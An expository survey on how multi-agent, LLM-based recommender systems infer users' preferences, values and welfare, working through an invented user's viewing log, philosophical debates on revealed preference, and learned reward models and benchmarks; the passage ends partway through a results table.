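# Inferring users' preferences and values in multi-agent recommender systems

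## Recommender systems built from several agents

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Video services use recommenders to fill a feed, and shops use them to suggest the next purchase. In the last few years, researchers have begun to build recommenders from several programs that share the work or compete over it. Most of these programs run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. Any recommender has to estimate what the user wants, usually from what she did before.

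### What a recommender has to go on

The estimate starts from an interaction log, the record of what the service showed a user and what she then did. One line might hold a time, a clip, the clip's place in the feed and the number of seconds she watched. What the service showed her, called her exposure, matters as much as what she did because it limits what she could have chosen. Without a record of exposure, a missing click could mean that she disliked the clip, scrolled past without noticing it, or never had the chance to see it.

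Explicit feedback is an opinion that users give when asked, such as a star rating or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the service records as people use it, such as clicks, watch time and purchases. Explicit feedback is rarer because giving it takes time. Implicit feedback is plentiful because it requires no extra effort from users, but inferring their preferences from it requires an assumption about why people click.

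In one week, a video service shows Mara, an invented user, 60 game clips and 20 science clips. She finishes 42 of the game clips and 10 of the science clips. On Sunday the service asks what she would like, and she says more science and fewer games.

She finished 42 game clips and 10 science clips, a ratio of 4.2, mostly because the service showed her three game clips for every science clip. She finished 70% of the game clips she was shown and 50% of the science clips, a ratio of only 1.4. The log is therefore evidence of a modest preference for games, at least among the clips she was shown. Her answer on Sunday points the other way, and these figures can't determine whether a recommender should follow the log or her answer.

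Recommender systems usually turn a log into predictions by representing every user and every item as a vector, a list of numbers, and scoring each pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With two entries, Mara might be (0.8, 0.5), a game clip (0.9, 0.1) and a science clip (0.1, 0.9). The game clip then scores 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77 and the science clip 0.08 + 0.45 = 0.53, so the game clip goes first. Training starts from arbitrary vectors and adjusts them, one log line at a time, until pairs that ended in a finished clip tend to score higher than pairs that did not. Because all users share the item vectors, what people with similar histories finished affects what Mara gets, which is called collaborative filtering. Real vectors are much longer, and their entries seldom correspond to a clear category such as "games". Many systems also compute a user's vector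 from the sequence of her recent items, which turns the task into predicting her next interaction. These methods don't use Mara's Sunday answer unless the designers add an input for it.

### Agents and multi-agent systems

An agent is a program that keeps state, chooses actions and can use tools or send messages. *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) describes an LLM agent as having five parts, which are a language model, observable inputs, possible outputs, tools, and a memory that persists between steps. Such an agent is a recommender agent if its outputs include actions such as retrieving, ranking, asking and explaining, its tools can access the catalogue and users' feedback, and its objective is a measure of recommendation quality.

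On this account, a single prompt that asks a model for five films is not agentic. Full autonomy requires a loop in which the program observes, plans, acts, checks the outcome and picks its own next step. On the same account, though, a system can be partly agentic. A pipeline whose designer fixed the order of the steps can still have specialised parts, tools and memory, which make it agentic in structure though not in control.

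Memory deserves attention because it is where an agent keeps the preferences it infers. Their scheme gives every stored item a timestamp, a count of how often the agent has modified it, and a label that separates a one-off episode from a lasting fact. An agent could label Mara's Sunday answer as an episode, in which case it might fade by the following weekend, or as a lasting fact, in which case it could keep shaping her feed after she has changed her mind.

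Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo then define a multi-agent system as a set of agents, a shared environment and a communication protocol. In a recommender, the environment holds the catalogue, the users' histories, the current candidates and the feedback. The protocol consists of a matrix of zeros and ones, which specifies which agents may send messages to which others, and a list of permitted message types. In their smallest example, which has two agents, a recommendation agent sends a ranked list of candidates to an evaluation agent, which replies with a compliance report listing any items that break the shop's policy. Some agents can run on a conventional ranking model or a set of hand-written rules instead of an LLM.

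### One request, four agents

Suppose Mara opens the video app on Monday evening, and the service divides its work among four agents.

1. A profiler reads her log and her Sunday answer and writes a short summary, perhaps "finishes most game clips; asks for more science".
2. A retriever uses the summary to pull a few hundred candidate clips from the catalogue, with a search cheap enough to run over all of it.
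3. A ranker scores the candidates one by one and puts them in order.
4. A checker compares the top of the list with whatever rules the service has set, such as age limits or a ban on repeats. It passes the list to Mara's screen or sends it back to the ranker with its objections.

The ranker in this chain may never read the log. It works from the profiler's summary, so if the summary leaves out the Sunday answer, the ranker cannot recover it.

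Published systems vary the chain of agents. *MACRec* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) has a central manager agent that alternates between reasoning about the task, calling another agent and reading the reply. The manager can call an analyst, which looks up a user's profile and past interactions, or a searcher, which consults a source such as Wikipedia. Before the manager retries a task, a reflector reviews its previous answer. The reflector may correct a clerical error, such as leaving an item out of the ranking, or a substantive one, such as ignoring the few films the user had rated highly.

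The gaming company Roblox has tried a longer chain of agents, which Hui, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward Safe and Human-Aligned Game Conversational Recommendation via Multi-Agent Decomposition*. When a player types a request, one agent screens it for attempts to extract harmful content. Others work out the player's intent and gather candidate games with more than ten tools. Two different LLMs then score each game on popularity, match with the player's preferences, similarity to past choices, genre and suitability for the player's age, and the system takes a weighted average. A reflection agent rechecks the top candidates using long descriptions of each game, which would be impractical to read for the whole pool. The final ranking therefore combines the player's inferred preferences with other considerations, such as popularity and age limits.

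### Three arrangements under one name

Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Information Seeking*, surveyed work on recommenders with LLM agents up to March 2026. They counted roughly 30 papers from 2024 and 90 from 2025, and put the share with several coordinated agents at 22.2% in 2024 and 28.6% in the early months of 2026. They classify agents by whether they assist a conventional recommender, replace it, or simulate its users. A different classification is more useful for examining whose preferences a system infers and for what purpose, because "multi-agent" covers three arrangements that have little in common.

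When agents divide the labour, they all belong to one recommender and work towards one result, as in Mara's Monday request. If two of them reach different conclusions about her, at least one has made a mistake or lacks some of the evidence. The extra agents may not be worth using. In a pilot by Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, a single LLM call was competitive with a multi-agent system on representative samples.

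Developers can use agents to simulate users, which lets them train or test a recommender without people. *RecThinker* (2026) cites Agent4Rec, which gives each simulated user a profile, a memory and a set of actions, such as turning to the next page of recommendations. The designers know what each simulated user prefers because they wrote it into the profile, so they can easily count errors, but this doesn't show how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

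In the last arrangement, the agents act for different parties, called principals. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) models a market in which a user's own agent turns her request into a structured need and sends it to several competing platforms. Each platform proposes an item with a written case for it, the user's agent draws up a shortlist, and the user decides whether to buy. Agents in this setting can disagree even when none of them has made an error. A platform's agent may understand the user well and still oversell its product, so the user's agent has to treat each message as both information and a sales pitch.

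### An auction from 2005

Recommender systems were built from several agents before they used language models. In *A market-based approach to recommender systems*, Wei, Moreau and Jennings (2005) observed that no recommendation method is best for all users in all situations, and that different methods score items on different scales. They therefore made each method an agent and had the agents compete by bidding for space in a sidebar of the user's web browser.

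Whenever the user opens a page, each agent submits ten bids, a bid being a recommended document with a price attached. An auctioneer agent displays the ten highest bids in order of price and charges each winner what it bid. The user then follows some of the links, and the agents that supplied them receive a reward. Wei and colleagues distinguish an item's internal quality, the score its own method gives it, from its user-perceived quality, how well it satisfies the user. Only perceived quality enters the reward:

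R = δ × Q × L − α × |A − B|

Q is the perceived quality of the item, L is the highest bid that failed to win a place, B is the agent's own bid, and A is the historical average price at that rank. The constants δ and α were both 1.5 in the simulations.

The second term makes the average price, A, the most profitable bid. Suppose Q is 2, L is 100 and A is 130. An agent that bids 130 receives 300 and keeps 170 after paying its bid. A bid of 120 brings a reward of 285 and a profit of 165, while a bid of 140 brings the same reward and a profit of 145. Bidding below the average reduces profit because α is larger than 1: an agent that bids 10 too little saves 10 on the price but loses 15 on the reward. The agents do not know A, so they find it by changing their price a little and checking whether profit rises. An agent raises its next bid if its item did not reach the sidebar, and lowers it if the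 item appeared there but did not attract the user. Wei and colleagues argue that prices then settle in the order of perceived quality, so that the best items end up at the top, and the results of their simulations with nine competing agents supported this.

The user in those simulations was also a program. It gave each item a quality between 0 and 100 and accepted anything at or above 60. In a second version, it read down the list and stopped at the first item that reached 80. Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of ten in which the sixth item is worth 82 and the seventh 90. The user who stops at the sixth item never sees the seventh, so the agent that supplied the best item on the list earns nothing, and someone looking only at the selections couldn't tell that item from a bad one. In a later evaluation, Wei, Jennings and colleagues (2008) reported that the combined market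 performed better than any of its individual recommenders.

The agents divide the labour within one system, even though they bid against each other. Their credits are internal bookkeeping, and no agent earns money for an outside party. Wei and colleagues contrast this with search engines' advertising auctions, where businesses pay real money and the ranking depends on how much they are willing to pay.

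### Scoring a recommender on one hidden item

Researchers who have a log but no live users commonly test a recommender by hiding each user's last interaction, having the system rank a set of candidates that includes the hidden item, and recording that item's rank. They summarise the results with two scores.

The hit rate at K (HR@K) is the share of users whose hidden item appears anywhere in the top K places. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG@K) also depends on the item's position, and is larger when the item is nearer the top. With one hidden item at rank r, it equals 1 / log₂(r + 1) if r is at most K, and 0 otherwise. The following example shows both metrics for four users with K = 10.

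| User | Rank of hidden item | HR@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.46 |

If the recommender moved user C's item from seventh place to first, HR@10 would stay at 0.75 and NDCG@10 would rise to about 0.63.

In Mara's case, the hidden item would be the last clip she finished. If that clip is typical of her week, there is about a four in five chance (42 in 52) that it is a game. A ranker that puts games first and ignores her Sunday answer can therefore do well on both scores.

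The scores also depend on how hard the test is. With 20 candidates, a random order reaches an HR@10 of 0.5, and with 1,000 candidates it reaches 0.01. Some tests accept several right answers, which also makes a hit easier. Hui and colleagues report a 20% improvement in the hit rate at 5 for the Roblox system, on 553 player requests with an average of 14.2 acceptable games each. That figure is not comparable to a hit rate from a test with a single hidden item.

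## Behaviour, preference, value and welfare

A recommender can do well on a hidden-item test without using what Mara said on Sunday. Whether that is a flaw in the test depends on what a recommender is supposed to infer about her, and researchers use "preference" to mean several different things. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since contradicted.

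### Six terms and the evidence for each

A choice is the option a person takes from those available. A log records choices fairly directly, but the options are easy to misdescribe. Mara sees one clip at a time and either finishes it or swipes to another she hasn't seen yet, so she never picks between a game clip and a science clip.

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple method in which X is at least as good as Y for someone if she ever chose X when Y was available, and she is indifferent if she has also chosen Y when X was available. Mara finished 42 game clips and left 18 unfinished. If all game clips count as one option, she counts as indifferent between finishing one and moving on under this method, so recommenders use rates instead. Economists often rule out such reversals by assuming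 the weak axiom of revealed preference, which states that a person who picks X over Y from one set of options will not pick Y over X from another.

People sometimes break this axiom for good reasons. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a guest stays for tea when the alternative is to go home, but leaves in a hurry when his friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about his host from the offer. Mara might likewise close the app because of an unpleasant clip that came just before a science one. In the log, her exit would then look like evidence against a preference for science.

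A stated preference is what a user says she wants when someone asks. Her answer can be treated as one more piece of behaviour, like a click, or as a report from the one person with direct access to her mind. On the first reading, Mara's Sunday answer is a single observation next to 80 clips, but on the second it could outweigh all of them. Some psychologists doubt that there is always a preference to report. They think people often construct one when asked, so the wording of the question affects the answer.

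A reflective preference is what a user wants after considering her goals and her own behaviour. Ashton and Franklin (2022) use the related idea of a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes she didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who is glad to enjoy it has what they call a righteous pleasure. Mara's Sunday answer isn't necessarily reflective, since she may have given it in two seconds. Better evidence would be what she says after seeing the figures for her week, whether she repeats it a month later, and whether she acts on it.

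*Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) gives two possible explanations for why a user says one thing and does another. She may not understand her own desires, in which case recommendations that follow her behaviour will suit her. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour, in which case the same recommendations will reinforce behaviour she wants to change. The log of her behaviour could look the same in both cases.

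A value is a lasting aim or standard that guides a person's choices across many situations. The usual evidence of a user's values is a questionnaire or interview about what matters to them. A pattern that recurs in different parts of their life is also relevant.

Welfare is how well a user's life goes, and what counts as evidence of it depends on the theory of welfare. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, sorts these theories into three families. On mental state theories, she is well off if she has experiences such as happiness or pleasure. On preference satisfaction theories, she is well off if she gets what she prefers, whether or not she feels anything as a result. On objective list theories, she is well off if she has certain goods, such as health, education and friendship. Watch time measures none of these. Ekstrand and Willemsen recount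 a 2014 keynote in which Neil Hunt pointed out that Netflix can't tell from its main metric, people watching films, whether a user benefits from the service or is addicted to it.

### Schwartz's ten basic values

Schwartz's theory of values is widely used in psychology. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements he thinks all people face: biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of groups.

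| Value | What the person aims for | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
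| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that might upset others or violate norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

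The list forms a circle, with universalism next to self-direction. Values close together, such as achievement and power, have similar motives, so a person can pursue both at once. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change opposes conservation because someone who seeks novelty will find it harder to preserve old customs. Self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence because someone intent on her own success may get in the way of people who need her help.

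Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries also added items they thought his survey had missed, and the analysis found no further basic values. Anyone inferring values from logs could check the results against the circle. If a behaviour correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another, its correlations with the rest should fall step by step around the circle from the first to the second. The check works on a population of users, not on one person. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience conflict between openness and conservation, so a profile that gives Mara high scores on both isn't necessarily wrong.

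A value is meant to outlast an interest in a topic because it is not about the topic. If Mara watches clips of a game for stimulation, she will probably look for it elsewhere when she tires of the game, perhaps in another game or in rock climbing. But a count of the clips she finished cannot show whether she watched them for stimulation, to improve her own play (which would suggest achievement), or to have something to talk about with a younger cousin (which would suggest benevolence).

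Values do change, though. Schwartz finds that people usually give more weight to values they can easily attain. For example, people whose jobs allow them freedom come to care more about self-direction. Power and security, however, matter more to people who lack them. Since these shifts follow things like work, hardship and age, a value profile should go out of date more slowly than a list of favourite topics, but it still needs to include the date it was made.

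### The argument for reading preference off behaviour

Designers who train a recommender on clicks and watch time, and who say that it serves its users, rely on something like this argument:

1. The user chose among options she knew.
2. She chose what she preferred.
3. What she preferred then is what should count.

The recommender should therefore go by her choices.

Suppose the service has an excellent series about volcanoes but has never shown it to Mara. The claim that she chose among options she knew gives no guidance about this series. A defender can reasonably reply that choices only rank the options on offer, and that the service can sometimes show her unfamiliar items. But the defender then concedes a lot, because the service decides what is on offer, so the log partly reflects its earlier guesses about her.

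A mistaken click is a problem for the claim that Mara chose what she preferred. If her thumb slipped, she made no choice. Such slips largely average out over many clicks, and finishing a clip is harder to do by accident. Misleading thumbnails push everyone towards the same clips, so their effect doesn't average out. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, deals with such cases by describing the options as the chooser saw them. Mara chose a clip that looked like a documentary, and she does prefer documentaries. Thoma accepts that this brings in a limited amount of psychology, since the observer has to know what the chooser believed. A typical log doesn't record those beliefs. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against several recent defences of the theory.

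Suppose that Mara buys a fishing rod for her father, and the shop recommends fishing tackle to her for a month. She knew the options and bought what she wanted. The shop wrongly inferred that she wanted a rod for herself, and the defender can again redescribe the choice by saying that she preferred her father to have one. But the case also shows that people sometimes choose for someone else's benefit. If "what should count" means what is good for the user, even a true account of her preferences may not identify it.

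The argument so far assumes that only Mara uses her account. Suppose her brother uses it too, and that 30 of the 60 game clips went to him, of which he finished 27. Mara then finished 15 of her 30 game clips, or 50%, which is the same as her rate for science clips, so her apparent preference for games disappears. A defender of behavioural evidence will say that the problem is with the data rather than with this kind of evidence. That seems right, although the service first has to notice that two people are using the account.

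The recovering gambler who still clicks on betting links is harder to explain away. He knows what the link is, clicks on purpose, and wants to bet at that moment, so we can only dispute whether that momentary preference should count. A defender of relying on behaviour might say that he knows his own life better than any platform does, and that overruling him is paternalistic. A better defence is that he may also have asked his bank to block payments to betting firms, and a fair reading of his behaviour would include that. But then his choices conflict, and someone has to decide whether the block represents him better than the click. Welfare economists sometimes set aside choices that people make under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that nothing in a theory of preferences settles which conditions are ancillary.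 Settling that takes a judgement about what is good for people, which more click data cannot provide.

Part of the trouble may be the word "preference", which Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* says has two senses, one closely tied to choice and the other to welfare. The gambler prefers to bet in the first sense, which supports the claim that he chose what he preferred, but his preference in the second sense is more plausibly the one that should count. The argument works only if both claims use "preference" in the same sense. Some economists avoid the difficulty by treating preferences as nothing more than patterns in choices. This makes it true by definition that people choose what they prefer, but it gives no reason to think that satisfying such a preference benefits anyone.

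### Four views of what should decide

The best case for relying on behaviour is that it is evidence of welfare, even if getting what one chose is not the same as being well off. Fumagalli quotes a version of this view from Hausman and McPherson, in which preferences reliably indicate welfare if people seek to benefit themselves and judge well what is good for them. The gift fails the first condition and the gambler fails the second, but most people choosing a video on an ordinary evening probably meet both. Relying on behaviour also means that nobody at the company has to decide how Mara should live. Ekstrand and Willemsen cite the engineer Xavier Amatriain, whose experience at Netflix and elsewhere was that implicit signals are "almost always" better than explicit ones. This gives limited support, because "better" is usually measured by how users respond, which is also behaviour.

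Fumagalli argues that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, which are those people can form with accurate information and some thought. This standard lets users judge what is good for them, but it doesn't count clicks on the misleading thumbnail, or the bet if the gambler on reflection wants to stop. Mara may not know that the service showed her three game clips for every science clip. After learning this, she might ask for a different mix or decide that she was happy with the games. Fumagalli rejects the more ambitious standard of what she would want with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Critics of that standard say that such a person would be so unlike Mara that the person's wishes might have no bearing on Mara's good.

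Critics also say that nobody can specify how much information is enough without making a value judgement. Fumagalli replies that information and consistency come in degrees, and that the standard can justifiably vary with the person and the decision. This answers the complaint that the standard is vague, but a designer still has to decide what the standard should be.

Edelman and colleagues argue that any ranking of preferences leaves out too much. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. They want "thick models of value", which represent why a person cares about something and how her values relate to one another. The word "thick" comes from philosophy. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) explains that a thin concept such as "bad" evaluates something but hardly describes it, while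 a thick concept such as "cruel" also describes it.

Edelman and colleagues also argue that writing values down in ordinary language isn't enough. Plain text doesn't specify how one aim bears on another, and after a long conversation it is hard to separate what the user wanted from what the model suggested and she accepted. This matters for recommenders with LLM agents, because a profiler tends to produce text summaries such as "asks for more science". They describe four ways to add structure, which a designer can combine: restrict what counts as a value, for example by excluding mere means to an end; require a link to a real practice or to a situation in which the person had to choose; ask whether the value holds up from several points of view, as honesty does; or require it to improve on an earlier value, say by correcting an omission.

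Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method from Klingefjord and colleagues. An LLM asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection they paid attention to whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation, and those judgements formed a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered both the process and the result fair, even if their own value did not win.

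Such an interview might reveal that Mara wants clips that leave her able to explain something to a friend. That would be more useful than "science over games", because it would include a good clip about how a game was designed and exclude a dull science clip. But Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and the abortion study was not about recommendations. Edelman and colleagues also say that they constrain only the form of values and leave the content to each person, but it is doubtful that form and content can be separated so neatly. They give acquiring wealth as an example of a mere means to an end, whereas Schwartz includes control over resources in power, one of his ten basic values. A person whose life revolves around money would therefore have a value by Schwartz's account but perhaps none by theirs.

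The remaining view is that some things are good for users whether or not they prefer them. It is most appealing when neither behaviour nor words seem a safe guide. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, asks what a platform should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder, she says she wants dieting videos, and research indicates that such videos harm people in her position. Following her stated preference could harm her, and reflection may not change that preference. If health matters in its own right, the platform has a reason to withhold the videos despite her request. People also adapt their wishes to poor circumstances, so a user who expects little may be content with very little. The obvious objection is that someone has to decide which goods count and when they override the user's preferences, and a company that earns money from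 users' attention is a poor candidate.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes that when it is uncertain whether a suggestion would leave the user better off, a recommender should either abstain and let her choose, or favour cautious suggestions that are less likely to turn out badly. A travel app can easily do either, but a video feed that always plays another clip can hardly abstain, though it can still be cautious.

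### Values that belong to society

All four views, as stated so far, concern what is good for one user. Stray and colleagues define values more widely, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". They combined four existing compilations, including a large BBC study of its users, with the results of a workshop of about 40 people. Of the 29 who stated their background, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all participants worked in the United States, and the organisers tried to compensate by adding sources such as African philosophical traditions that emphasise bonds among people.

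The resulting catalogue has 32 entries under six themes. Usefulness includes users' control over what they see. Well-being ranges from mental health to entertainment. Legal and human rights include privacy and fairness, and public discourse includes accuracy, diversity and civic engagement. The fifth theme is safety. The sixth, societal values, consists of progress, labour, tradition, environmental sustainability and duty. Stray and colleagues note that these societal values did not come up in their workshop or reading as particularly relevant to online platforms, and that their importance varies between cultures.

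Many entries outside that last group also concern more than one person. Fairness to creators depends on how a service distributes exposure among them across all users' feeds. A recommendation can affect people who have never used the service, for example by sending crowds to a previously little-known village. Diversity in the news may serve democratic aims such as tolerance, even if a particular reader would be happier without it. Stray and colleagues warn that society may suffer if designers consider only the well-being of individuals.

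Economists would try to handle this with a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's preferences into a single score. Collaborative filtering already does something similar with users' clicks. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier version of the same paper, points out that designers who use such a rule still make moral decisions, because they choose what people vote on. Even a profiler that understood Mara perfectly would not learn from her whether the service treats its science creators fairly. Someone at the service has to decide what fair treatment means and build it into the ranker or the checker.

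## Reward models learned from behaviour

Designers who rely on behaviour usually use the logged data to train a reward model, a function that gives each possible recommendation a score. They then train the recommender to maximise that score, so errors in the reward model become errors in what users see.

### From finish rates to rewards

Many reward models start from the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a reward, and the chance of choosing option A over option B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

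P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If options A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person picks A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. It never reaches 100%, so the model allows for people sometimes picking the worse option.

Learning from a log means running this calculation backwards, from the choices to the rewards that make them most likely. The difference in rewards is then the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. Let Mara's two options be finishing a clip and moving on, with a reward of 0 for moving on. Her finish rate of 70% for game clips then gives them a reward of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, and her rate of 50% for science clips gives them a reward of ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.

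With only 80 clips, a standard 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about −0.2 to 1.9, so the week's log doesn't rule out that Mara likes both equally. Services reduce this uncertainty by fitting one model to many users at once, which assumes that she resembles people with similar histories. The calculation also assumes that moving on is worth the same to her every time, even at midnight when she wants to sleep.

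### Clips she never noticed

The rates of 70% and 50% are shares of the clips that the service showed her. Suppose she noticed all the game clips but only 12 (60%) of the 20 science clips. Science clips on this service often open with a silent title card, and she swiped past the other eight before she could tell what they were. She finished ten of the 12 she noticed, so her finish rate for noticed science clips is 83%. The reward for science rises to ln(10 / 2) = 1.61, which is now 0.76 higher than the reward for games.

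The share of clips Mara finishes equals the share she notices times the share of noticed clips that she finishes. For science, that is 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.50. Dividing the share she finishes by the share she notices therefore corrects for exposure. A designer can do this by counting each finished science clip as 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 finishes, a technique called inverse propensity weighting. It becomes unreliable for items that users rarely notice. If Mara noticed only 5% of the clips in a category, each finish would count as 20, and one accidental finish could change her profile substantially.

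A bigger difficulty is that the log seldom contains the noticing rate. Mara finished half of the science clips, so she must have noticed at least half, but the exact share wasn't recorded. If she noticed about 71% of them, she likes science and games equally. If she noticed more, she prefers games, and if she noticed fewer, she prefers science.

Services can estimate how likely a user is to have taken in a clip from how long it stayed on the screen, or by placing the same clips at random positions in the feed and comparing the results. Screen time is ambiguous, though, because a swipe after half a second could mean that the user didn't take in the clip or that they recognised a presenter they can't stand.

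### Rewards for sequences of choices

So far we have considered each clip separately, but Mara might sit through a dull two-minute introduction because she expects the rest of the series to be good. A model based on finish rates would count this as evidence that she likes dull introductions.

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant for cases like this. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that collects the most of a given reward over time, while the inverse version looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. If Mara plans ahead, it could give the introduction a low reward and the later episodes a high one.

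Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, trace how these methods developed. Early methods selected the reward under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that the chance of a sequence of actions is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is the logistic choice model again, with whole sequences as the options. It allows for mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are less likely.

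A reward model learned from Mara's behaviour last week could also rank next month's clips. Copying her behaviour would be simpler, but the copy would only cover situations like last week's.

In *PrefRec*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) instead learn a reward from comparisons, because they regard expert demonstrations as costly. They want a recommender that makes users stay longer in each session and come back sooner. It is hard to tell which clip led to a visit three days later, but much easier to compare two histories and pick the one in which the user became more active.

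In this system, each history is a stretch of 100 requests for recommendations, which can span several sessions. A neural network gives each request a reward, and the total for each history goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. For example, if the rewards in one very short history are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 (total 1.0) and those in another are 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3 (total 0.2), the model gives the first a 69% chance of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded verdicts. Nobody labels which request made the difference, but over thousands of comparisons, the kinds of recommendation that often appear in winning histories get higher rewards.

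Xue and colleagues used a script to compare users' histories in their experiment, although they describe the method as learning from human preferences. For each session, the script divided the number of requests by that user's average, rounded down and capped the result at 5. If Mara averages 10 requests, a session of 25 scores 2 and a session of 9 scores 0. A similar formula scored how soon users returned. The script chose whichever history had the higher total, so a long evening on the app would count as an improvement even if Mara regretted it. The method would work equally well with human judges, who might rate that evening differently.

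The data came from about 100,000 users of a short-video platform, with 20,000 pairs for the comparisons. On users held out from training, PrefRec scored 21% above the best rival method for session length and 55% above it for frequency of visits. These figures are estimates from old logs, with more weight given to recorded sessions that the new recommender would probably have reproduced. The rival methods also seem to have trained on the same learned reward. If so, the gains come from how PrefRec uses that reward, and we can't conclude from them whether a learned reward beats a hand-written one. We also can't tell from a higher score whether the recommendations changed what users want.

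### Separating interest from conformity

Mara may finish a game clip because she likes the game, or because all her friends are talking about it. In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a personalised reward model designed to separate these causes, which they call interest and conformity.

The model learns one vector for a user from written descriptions in her profile, which helps when her log is short. It learns a second by collaborative filtering on a graph that links users to the items they used. Two small networks then turn this second vector into an interest vector and a conformity vector. The system combines them and scores the proposed action by comparing the result with the action's vector.

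Popularity is supposed to make the two networks differ. An item with popularity p, which ranges from 0 to 1, has a weight of exp(1 − p) for interest and exp(p) for conformity. A hit clip with p = 0.9 has weights of 1.11 and 2.46, and an obscure clip with p = 0.1 has the reverse. The idea is that an obscure clip is better evidence of Mara's own taste, since fewer people were steering her towards it.

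As printed, however, the formula doesn't do this. It adds the negative logarithm of the weight to the training loss. The weight depends on the item's popularity, which the networks can't change, so the added term has no effect on training. Both networks then have the same objective, and only a separate penalty on overlap pushes their vectors apart. The code may multiply by the weight instead, but the implementation appendix repeats the printed formula.

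Even if the weights worked, popularity would be a rough guide to conformity. Some clips are popular because they are good, and Mara might watch an obscure one only because a friend made it. Zhang and colleagues caution that two branches do not guarantee true separation. The combined score also includes the conformity vector, so following the crowd still earns some reward.

An LLM judged the system on ETAPP, a set of personal-assistant tasks such as scheduling and shopping for 16 user personas. The full system scored 0.771 out of 1, and it scored 0.760 without the neural reward model. Removing only the interest branch lowered the score to 0.719, and removing only the conformity branch lowered it to 0.721. The system therefore did worse with one branch than with no reward model at all, which is hard to explain if each branch captures what its name suggests. The other test used merchants on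 a wholesale platform, so neither test resembles a video feed.

The framework also judges each reward against that user's own past rewards, which made more difference. Suppose Mara's rewards are usually around 0.4 and another user's around 0.8. A reward of 0.5 looks poor against the pooled average of 0.6, but it is good for Mara. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a running average and spread for each user. Without this correction, the score fell to 0.725.

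In a blinded study, 15 experts also preferred the full system's answers on 20 tasks, especially for relevance to the user. The experts judged what would suit someone described in a profile. This is easier to arrange than asking users about their own recommendations, but it is weaker evidence.

### RecRM-Bench and the gated reward

A recommender built from LLM agents can fail in ways that a conventional ranker can't, such as inventing a restaurant, ignoring the required format, or answering a different question from the one the user asked. A reward based only on clicks gives it little guidance about these failures. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore built *RecRM-Bench*, a benchmark for training and testing several reward models side by side. It has 1,073,779 entries from Meituan, a Chinese platform for food delivery, travel and other local services, and covers four dimensions. One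 of these, user behaviour, is split into two tasks, so there are five models.

| Task | Entries | Source of the labels | Best untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 8,422 | LLM judge, plus flaws inserted by an LLM | 64.8% accuracy | 72.7% accuracy |
| Factual consistency | 9,391 | People, then an LLM | 67.3% accuracy | 70.7% accuracy |
| Relevance to the request | 19,456 | People, then an LLM | 79.3% accuracy | 89.4% accuracy |
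| Behaviour: ranking items | 75,648 | Clicks and orders | 57.9% AUC | 86.3% AUC |
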